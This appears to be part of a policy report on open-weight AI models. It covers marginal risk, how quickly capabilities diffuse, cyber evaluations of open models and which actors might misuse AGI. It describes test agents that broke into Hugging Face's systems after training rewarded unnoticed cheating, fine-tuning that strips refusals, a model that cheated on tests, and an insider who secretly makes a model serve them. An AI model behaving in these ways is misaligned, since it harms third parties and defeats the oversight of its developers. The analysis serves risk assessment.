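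Part of this argument also applies to open models. If thousands of companies build on the same free model, they share its flaws, and attackers can search their own copy for those flaws without anyone watching. Variety protects against this danger, and a market of several closed models could also provide it. The point about neglected defences is stronger, but it only counts against relying on restrictions without also preparing defences.

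Kapoor and Narayanan extended the argument in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought cyber and biological dangers justified extraordinary limits on what companies may release. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it rests on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. They cite encryption as a cautionary example. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed government access to encrypted data, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and online banking now depends on encryption.

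Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that software has been "superhuman" at finding security flaws for years. Fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to other software until something breaks, have long been free to download. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to the systems being tested. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions in computer security were painful, and that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites. Unlike fuzzers, the AI agents of 2026 can also plan an attack around a flaw they find.

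### What Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded

Even in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that some of their advice could backfire. They sorted policies for resilience into those that would help whatever AI becomes, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, and those that would help only if AI is a normal technology. Open releases are in the second group, because they could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

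Their tone on misuse has since become less confident. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan summarised the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track". By May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies were at real risk. They described the American government's investment in resilience as underwhelming. They also accepted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and had little objection to testing before release.

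They still maintain that nonproliferation can gain at most a few months, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely. They conclude that governments should put that effort into defences instead, including AI-assisted security tests for organisations that cannot afford their own. This is close to Toner's position. The weak point is the American government, which by their own account is bad at the patient work across many agencies that resilience requires. If it does not improve, most of their alternative to restrictions may never be carried out.

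Narayanan has made a larger concession about AI systems that improve themselves. In a July conference address, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In September, he responded to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. He denied that they showed an intelligence explosion was near, since companies whose AI writes nearly all their code still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. But he wrote that a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, could end human control, and that regulators should target this before they target compute. In 2025, he and Kapoor had mostly wanted regulators to address how people use AI rather than how companies develop it.

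### What open weights offer defenders

People can think AI very dangerous and still defend open weights because they do not want a few companies to decide who may use it for protection. In late 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined the debate over open models for the American military. According to its paper, *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, an organisation can run an open model on its own machines, adapt it with classified data, and hire another contractor to maintain it if the first one performs badly. Outsiders can study the weights to find out why a model fails. Competition from open models also makes it harder for a few suppliers to dominate the market.

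The same benefits matter to a hospital or water company defending its network. A defender who depends on a hosted model can lose access when the supplier changes its rules, and a model trained to refuse hacking requests may also refuse to look for flaws in the defender's own network. Determined attackers can avoid these refusals by training their own models or modifying existing ones. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that training models to refuse could therefore leave attackers better equipped than defenders.

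The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to this concern. *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack*, an early commentary, reports that Hugging Face used another AI to defend itself. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, afterwards had to ask OpenAI for records of what the attacking agents had done, and that he also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. The episode shows how much a defender can depend on information that only a frontier developer holds, although publishing a model's weights would not have given him those records.

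Supporters of open models often borrow an argument from open-source software, that more people looking at a program will find more of its flaws. The comparison is imperfect because a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way programmers read source code. Özcan and colleagues also note that many "open" developers withhold the training data and code, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model from scratch.

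Users of open-source software also want to install security fixes because the flaws endanger them, whereas people who want to misuse an open model will keep the old version after someone finds a way around its safeguards. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, considers this a basic disadvantage of open weights. People can trick closed models too, but a company can correct a closed model once it learns of the trick, while it cannot correct or recall downloaded copies of an open one.

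Licences do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence forbade. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it, and standard tests often miss the change. Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with fully open weights only where there is credible evidence that developers and society can manage the risks.

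Bengio accepts that open release has so far probably done more good than harm to safety, because it lets academics study the models. He also shares the worry about a few companies holding immense power. He proposes putting representatives of the public on their boards and giving trusted researchers controlled access to the weights. Controlled access would protect research, but a small hospital would still need a company's permission to use its model.

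### The marginal risk test

The marginal risk of releasing an open model is the extra risk it creates beyond what attackers can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. A model can help someone do harm and still add little risk, if that person could have got the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed a test for marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, present the paper as an attempt to add precision to the debate. To apply the test, an assessor describes a specific threat, estimates how serious it is without the model and how well existing defences deal with it, and then looks for evidence of what the model adds.

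Early evidence suggested that language models added little to the risk of a terrorist making a biological weapon. CSIS cites exercises in which teams with a language model planned such an attack about as well as teams without one. The American government's 2024 review of open models was inconclusive.

The following invented figures show how the test works. Suppose that without the open model, 50 groups would attempt an attack over a decade, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 50 × 0.001, or 0.05. If the model doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected number rises to 100 × 0.002, or 0.20. The marginal risk is the difference, 0.15 successful attacks per decade. Now suppose governments introduce DNA screening that stops four out of five attacks that would otherwise succeed.

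| Expected attacks per decade | Without the open model | With the open model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Screening | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

With both the open model and the screening, the world is slightly safer than it was with neither (0.04 against 0.05). Narayanan and Kapoor hope for this sort of result when they recommend spending on defences. Someone who favours restrictions can reply that, in the same table, screening without the open model is safer still. The model's benefits, including any improvement in the screening itself, would then have to outweigh the extra 0.03.

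The result also depends on what the assessor treats as already available. Suppose each generation of models raised an attacker's chance of success by 20 per cent. Assessors who compared each generation only with the last might consider every increase small enough to approve. After ten releases, attackers would be about six times as likely to succeed as at the start (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would reveal this increase, but it would also attribute to the newest model help that older ones already give. Assessors therefore need the comparison with the previous generation to decide whether to allow the next release, and the comparison with the fixed baseline to decide how much defence society needs.

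The exercises that CSIS cites used now-obsolete models, so their results are a poor guide to what current models add. Özcan and colleagues describe a broad consensus among the experts behind the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 that future models would significantly help motivated people with average expertise. Assessors should also test a model after fine-tuning has removed its safeguards, since an attacker would use that version. The marginal risk test is sound, but finding low marginal risk in one model does not show that the next model, let alone AGI, will also add little risk.

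### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, has argued that good AI will keep bad AI in check. The idea appeals to defenders of open weights because it implies that the spread of AI makes people safer. Most people do not want to destroy anything, so if everybody has an AGI, the AGIs used with good intentions should greatly outnumber the rest.

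Bengio, who has often debated LeCun, objects that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee that an AGI will behave well. Outnumbering an attacker may not help much either, since the attacker can choose a weapon that is hard to defend against. Bengio's example is a pathogen that someone prepares in secret and releases all at once, while the defenders still have to find a cure. Armies have mostly avoided such weapons, partly because a disease can infect their own side, but that risk would not deter an AI trying to eliminate humanity.

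LeCun's argument is reasonable for defences on the owner's own systems, such as repairing software or filtering email. But as Byrnes and others pointed out, good AIs may have no right to act outside those systems, however many there are.

An older proposal tries to solve this by agreeing on the rules in advance. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (about 2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann looked for ways to protect against AGI and advanced nanotechnology (precise control of matter at the atomic level) without putting one authority in charge. They expected the knowledge of how to build AGI to spread quickly even if the first developer kept its system locked up. An AGI at large would then be limited only by the rules that other computers enforce, and those rules fail if the AGI can break into the computers. A world safe against AGI must therefore already be safe against cyberattack, just as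 a world safe against advanced nanotechnology must already be safe against biological weapons.

Peterson and colleagues recommend capability-based security for computers, in which a program can use only the files and functions it has specific permission to use. A hijacked program can then do little damage. Researchers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. For physical weapons, they propose a network of automatic monitors that watch one another as well as everybody else. The monitors would reveal information to people only when they detected something matching criteria agreed beforehand. The design would be public, and all participating countries would switch the network on at the same time.

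This would give defensive machines permission to act, but it seems to conflict with the aim of avoiding central control. Peterson and colleagues say the finished network would hold an effective monopoly of force. No person would command it, but anyone who disagreed with its rules could not escape them.

They acknowledge a more immediate obstacle, which is that the world has spent trillions of dollars on insecure software and few owners will replace it all at once. They suggest growing secure systems inside the old ones until the old ones become unnecessary, much as cities make buildings safer against earthquakes whenever owners renovate. They doubt that a disaster would speed this up, because frightened organisations tend to spend more on the standard methods that have just failed. Like the slow defences in the previous section, decentralised defence therefore needs to begin long before an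 attack.

### Misuse without extinction

After the Hugging Face attack, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm wrote in the Breakthrough Journal that governments, criminals and other groups could use AI to do terrible damage. They do not claim expertise in AI, but after examining predictions of catastrophe from climate change and nuclear power, they have concluded that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. They think that debates about machine consciousness and human extinction have distracted attention from how people might misuse AI.

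The two writers explain the attack without assuming that the agents had a will of their own. Training had rewarded the agents for cheating that nobody noticed. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a badly secured environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents used methods that human hackers had used for decades. The writers see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in any commercial model with reasonable safeguards, and they compare the tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits.

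The explanation is plausible but not very reassuring, because an AGI can be unsafe in the relevant sense without having motives of its own. Tests are supposed to keep outsiders out of harm's way, but these agents broke into the systems of a company that had not agreed to take part. A reckless developer could repeat all of those conditions, and anyone with open weights can remove the safeguards.

The Breakthrough Journal essay also calls misalignment an incoherent idea, because people use the word both when a model obeys an order to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys by hacking a website to find an answer. The complaint about the word is fair, but both dangers remain, and the terms "malicious AGI" and "unsafe AGI" distinguish between them.

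Narayanan and Kapoor are most persuasive when they argue that extinction is a poor standard for judging risk. They criticise a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, and planners who asked only whether everyone would die could neglect it. Bengio agrees that the case for precaution does not require infinite losses, but he would still consider extinction. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such numbers personal judgements with no sound basis.

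This dispute matters less than it seems for much of the preparation, because screening DNA orders and hardening power grids are worthwhile against an attack that kills a hundred thousand people, whether or not a worse one is possible. It matters a great deal for a worldwide halt or a pivotal act, whose downsides are so large that people who expect only familiar kinds of catastrophe have little reason to accept them.

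## How quickly a new capability reaches other developers

Most people on both sides of the debate over restrictions expect dangerous capabilities to spread eventually, but they disagree about how long it will take. Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, while Hendrycks and colleagues hope chip controls will slow proliferation for much longer. Defenders need to know L, the lag between frontier developers and everyone else, because it limits how much of their work can wait until the danger is visible.

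Researchers can estimate how long a new capability takes to reach other developers by projecting when falling training costs will let a given actor afford to repeat the training. They can also measure how many months open-weight models take to match earlier closed ones. For a small group, cost projections usually give a lag of years, while recent model comparisons have given a lag of months. Both estimates can be right, because a small group can use a model that somebody else has published instead of training its own.

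### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how the same money buys better AI every year. A developer spends i dollars on training compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations b this buys, so b = f_h(i). The quality of the training methods determines the performance p that those operations produce, so p = f_a(b). Performance therefore depends on spending as p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i)). As chips get cheaper and methods improve, f_c(i) rises for every i.

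The spending needed for any fixed level of performance falls over time, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The performance that a fixed amount of spending buys also rises, which they call the performance effect. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train this year and $10 million a few years later. A group with $10 million can then train it, but a company with $100 million can train something better. The company will therefore usually be the first to develop the next dangerous capability, even though the previous one has spread.

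Leaders lose this advantage where extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the richest developer gains almost nothing from further progress and everyone else catches up. Some dangerous abilities may never need a large budget. Pilz and colleagues point out that training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and a small developer might be the first to build such a tool.

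The basic model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that nobody can use an AI model that somebody else trained. In practice, the leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which lengthens the lag. Copying, theft and the publication of weights shorten it.

### How long a price takes to fall

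In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program that sorts photographs into categories to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. By 2021 it cost $5, a 200-fold fall in four years, or a factor of about 3.8 a year. The cost of matching GPT-3 fell tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

Pilz and colleagues' figures for the causes are consistent with this. The performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for image classification every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends reduce costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

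These figures all stop at 2022, and a 2026 frontier model is very different from an image classifier, so the present rate could be higher or lower. Toner observes that a gaming chip can often do what took a world-class cluster a couple of years earlier, which suggests that costs fall much faster for some tasks. The illustration below therefore uses both a slow rate and a fast one.

If a capability costs C at first and its cost falls by a factor g each year, an actor with a budget of B can afford it after ln(C/B) / ln g years. For a capability that first costs $1 billion, this gives the following waits:

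| Budget | Wait if g = 3 | Wait if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 3 years |

If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, a control that multiplies it by m adds ln m / ln g years to the wait, whatever the original cost was. An export restriction might raise the cost by forcing buyers to pay smugglers. The same control adds less time when progress is faster. Doubling the cost adds about 7.6 months at g = 3 and 3.6 months at g = 10, while multiplying it by ten adds about 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10.

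Slowing the fall in cost can delay other developers longer than raising the cost once. If secrecy about training methods made the cost fall by a factor of 3 each year instead of 10, a project with $10 million would have to wait 4.2 years instead of two. But the secrecy would have to last, since a single leak could give everyone several years of improvements at once.

### Who wants the capability, and what enforcement costs

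An actor who can afford a dangerous capability may still decide it is not worth the money. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models this choice as a comparison between the capability's value to the actor and the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worthwhile, including more whom the authorities want to keep from having it. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy stays the same, because the authorities have more actors to stop.

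Raising the cost of a capability mainly affects actors who value it only slightly above its current price. Suppose that a capability costs $10 million and a control doubles the price. The control deters actors who value the capability at between $10 million and $20 million. A government that values it at $1 billion will still buy it, and a group that values it at $1 million was not yet willing to buy it at the original price.

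Sytsma thinks failure can be avoided, because a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Governments can keep a regime working longer by choosing enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. In a hypothetical example, the number of organisations that want a capability and can get it starts at ten and triples every year, reaching a thousand after 4.2 years. The cost of enforcement grows a hundredfold if inspectors have to watch each organisation, but only tenfold if it rises with the square root of their number. Checking the few factories that make advanced chips probably scales better than inspecting everyone who uses the chips.

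Sytsma recommends using the delay that controls provide to build defences and to restrict the other things an attacker needs, because those may stay scarce after the AI models become widely available. Pilz and colleagues give laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA as examples.

### How AISI measured the lag

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts recent open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI, a government body that has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, gives open and closed models the same tasks, finds an earlier closed model with scores similar to the open one's, and counts the months between their release dates. The calculation earlier in this report of when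 defensive work must begin uses the lag of 4 to 7 months.

Part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as finding flaws in a website. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, while the eight hardest require ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

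AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack without help. In a simulation called The Last Ones, the attacker starts inside a company's network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline figure.

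The simulated networks had no defenders and no alarms, so success on them does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns that the results apply only to hacking. Some evidence suggests that the lag is shrinking, but it is weak, because the 2026 range comes from two models and overlaps with the earlier range.

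Counting from release dates also leaves out the time a company uses a new model internally. If staff have used a model for three months before its release, the capability first appeared three months earlier than the count assumes. This extra time helps defenders only if the company tells them what the model can do.

### The models that followed

When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it saw large jumps in hacking ability. It could not tell whether open models would soon make similar jumps, but two later open models provide some evidence.

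Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, which the testers ran with their outer safeguards switched off. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leaders. In another test, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The leaders gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

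Kimi K3 completed the whole of The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, which may matter more to defenders than the average. The two strongest American models did so in six and seven. One success in ten gives only a rough estimate, but if the true chance were 10 per cent, an attacker who kept trying would have a better than even chance of success within seven attempts (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert somebody.

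Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model 410 attempts at ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of them, almost as many as Mythos Preview's 56. An ability that alarmed governments in April therefore reached an open model four to five months later. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of open ones. But the American standards institute NIST, which includes CAISI, also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

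By then the frontier had advanced. In Z.ai's own figures, reported in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent on ExploitBench and the newer Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent. The leader had a better capability by the time the older one spread, as the performance effect would predict.

### Short tasks and long attacks

Open models are closest to the frontier on short, well-defined tasks. In a November 2026 comparison described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the Israeli company A Security planted flaws in newly built web applications, so that no model could have seen them in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models tested. Those models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The comparison did not include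 Anthropic's Mythos, and A Security supplied the leads that each model had to follow.

A longer task leaves more room for a weaker model to get stuck. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, built two simulated attacks on company networks, and Wired reported the results in November. A restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol achieved about 81 per cent of the goals and a DeepSeek model 73 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The harder attack required breaking into one company to reach another, and there OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's 21. If the overall scores are simple averages of the two tests, DeepSeek's model must have done slightly better in the easier one.

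The gap is wider still in tests by the security company Irregular, which bases its scenarios on real incidents and requires the model to choose its own route and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. Two months earlier, Kimi K3 had become the first open model to complete any. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports results of nine out of ten for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the tests were not identical. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 followed a pattern of progress that Irregular first saw in closed models with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

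These scores do not directly give the lag in months, because the testers did not look for an older closed model with the same score. But they suggest that a single figure for the lag is misleading, since an open model can match a four-month-old closed model at finding flaws while being much further behind at running a whole operation. AGI would have to do long and varied work, so the tests of long attacks are probably the better guide to its lag.

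What models remember from training can also distort such comparisons. In a separate test, Irregular hid flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory. A high score may therefore partly reflect what a model saw in training. Closed models do this as well, so it does not necessarily favour open ones.

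Outside hacking, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. It had earlier put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The measurements that compare models by date are as follows:

| Open model | What the testers measured | Lag | Tester |
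|---|---|---|---|
| Several, January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months | CAISI, reported by Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
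| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months | NIST, reported by The Straits Times |

### Why rivals follow so closely

The cost formula can also estimate how far behind a rival is likely to be. If the leader spends k times as much as the rival, and the rival gets no other help, the lag is ln k / ln g years. A rival with half the leader's budget would be 7.6 months behind at g = 3, which is near the measured range. A rival with a tenth of the budget would be 2.1 years behind at g = 3 and a year behind even at g = 10.

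Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI. It could also raise money from investors, so revenue is a poor measure of what it spent on training. Still, Z.ai probably didn't stay within a few months of the frontier just by spending nearly as much as the leaders. It presumably also benefited from published research, open models and seeing what the leaders had shown to be possible.

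Another way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Distillation is often legitimate and costs less than training from scratch, but some developers have distilled models without permission. Just Security describes campaigns, disclosed in February 2026, that used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. It notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much the copying helped. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3.

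If that is true, distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so a collection of Fable's answers would contain few examples of them. Safeguards on a hosted model would then protect against copying as well as direct misuse. This explanation is speculative, and GLM-5.3 shows that any such protection is temporary. Only two months after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model and had gained its new hacking skills through longer and more varied training.

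Once a well-funded company has caught up and published its weights, nobody else has to pay for the original training. A group with $1 million might have to wait 6.3 years before it can afford to train the billion-dollar model in the illustration, but it can download a published equivalent straight away. For such a group, L is the shortest of the times needed to train, copy, steal or download the capability, so one developer publishing its weights can make the other barriers irrelevant.

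Running the models costs little by comparison. According to AISI, a full attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the Vals tests, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that Vals's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, thinks these prices give defenders a strong reason to use open models, but that restrictions on closed models may be less effective than their developers hoped.

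### Testing the worst case before release

Publishing a model can end the lag for everyone at once, so its developer needs to know beforehand what others could do with it. OpenAI tried to find out before it published the gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) altered the larger gpt-oss model as an attacker would, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. Developers of open models had usually tested only how often the published version refused dangerous requests.

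The researchers imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, good training software and at least $1 million of compute, but who could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using specialist data and a web browser, and in cybersecurity, by having it practise breaking into deliberately vulnerable programs.

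Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, to gauge how dangerous it was in absolute terms. They also compared it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba to gauge the marginal risk of release. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "high" risk threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

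In OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one measure and lower on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. It was also worse than o3 at hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

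This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it measures what a capable attacker could get. The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, since Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models in the same way. A bigger limitation is that the test used 2025 training methods, while a published model remains available as methods improve. GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can gain from further training. On one of Anthropic's benchmarks, GLM-5.2 failed every task, while GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of them. Z.ai probably had more skill and money than OpenAI's imagined attacker, but some future attackers will too.

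A worst-case test also depends on the developer being willing to delay or cancel a release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. After the release, Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities. Realtid reports that even without these changes, the model complied with 64 per cent of harmful requests that came with a cover story. Z.ai had also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but people who run their own copy can leave these out.

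### Whether the lag will be similar for AGI

The measurements come from models that cost far less than AGI might. Pilz and colleagues note that the compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010. If AGI first cost $100 billion, a project with $10 million could afford to train one after 8.4 years at g = 3, or four years at g = 10. The gap also widens if the leaders keep increasing their spending and rivals do not. With g = 3, a leader that doubled its spending every year would extend its lead over a rival with a fixed budget by about 7.6 months a year. So far, the lag between closed and open models seems to have shrunk even as the leaders spent more, but it could grow if AGI became too expensive for any company willing to publish its weights.

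Someone who obtains an AGI also needs compute to run it. A leading developer could run a very large number of copies, while a small group with the same weights might run only a few. The leader would therefore keep much of its advantage in work that needs many copies, such as research on a new weapon. Limited compute would be less of an obstacle to attacks that need only a few copies, and the low prices in the AISI and Vals tests suggest that current hacking attempts are of this kind.

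Self-improving AI could widen the gap much faster, as Kokotajlo expects. Suppose AI made the leader's research five times as fast and a rival got the same help four months later. The lag would still be four months, but it would equal 20 months of progress at the old rate. Defenders would face five times as many new capabilities in the same period. If the leader kept its methods secret, the rival might never get the same help, and the lag would grow. Leaked methods would reduce everyone's costs and shorten the lag. Measurements so far don't show which is more likely, because the AI systems of 2026 still depend on people to direct much of the research.

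A careful leading developer might reduce the gap on purpose. Pilz and colleagues consider a developer that correctly judges its new model to be uncontrollable and decides not to deploy it. Others continue to improve chips and training methods, so the ability to build such a model still spreads. If the abandoned model had cost $10 billion, a project with $1 billion could train its equivalent about two years later at g = 3. Its developers might not recognise the danger, or might decide to take the risk.

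## Who would build a malicious AGI, and whether they could

After a lag of a few months, many people can obtain a dangerous capability, but hardly any of them would want to do grave harm with it. The danger comes from a small minority, who differ greatly in their goals, their budgets and how long they can hide their work.

### Six kinds of actor

| Actor | Usual aim | Resources | Ability to keep a secret |
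|---|---|---|---|
| States | Power and security | Could train or steal an AGI and run many copies | High, sometimes for decades |
| Criminal groups | Money | Enough to rent, modify or steal models | Moderate, since partners and customers may talk |
| Terrorist groups | Political change and publicity | Usually small | Good in small cells, poor in large organisations |
| Apocalyptic sects | The end of the present world | From almost nothing to a large fortune | Good while members stay loyal |
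| Lone individuals | Revenge, fame or ideology | Whatever one person can buy or download | High, because nobody else knows the plan |
| Insiders at AI companies | Money, ideology, grievance or power | Access to the most capable models | High at first, though colleagues may notice |

Few of these actors want mass death. Most terrorist groups need supporters and want concessions from governments, and killing millions of people would deprive them of both. States want people to govern, and criminals want victims who can pay. The exceptions are sects such as Aum Shinrikyo, along with a few individuals and terrorist factions who see killing as an end in itself. Most of them are much poorer than the actors who want power or money.

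Actors who want power or money could cause a catastrophe without meaning to. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but it hid a programme employing tens of thousands of people until defectors described it years later. A state that built a malicious AGI as a weapon could similarly lose control of it. A gang that wanted only a ransom could shut down more hospitals than it intended.

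Insiders already have access that other actors must acquire. The FBI concluded that an American army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before he could stand trial, and a scientific panel found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the FBI's conclusion. At an AI company, one person with the right access might copy a model's weights. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a less visible danger, in which an insider trains a model to serve them secretly while it appears to serve everyone. That insider would not need their own money or compute.

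### Why malevolence might be worse than carelessness

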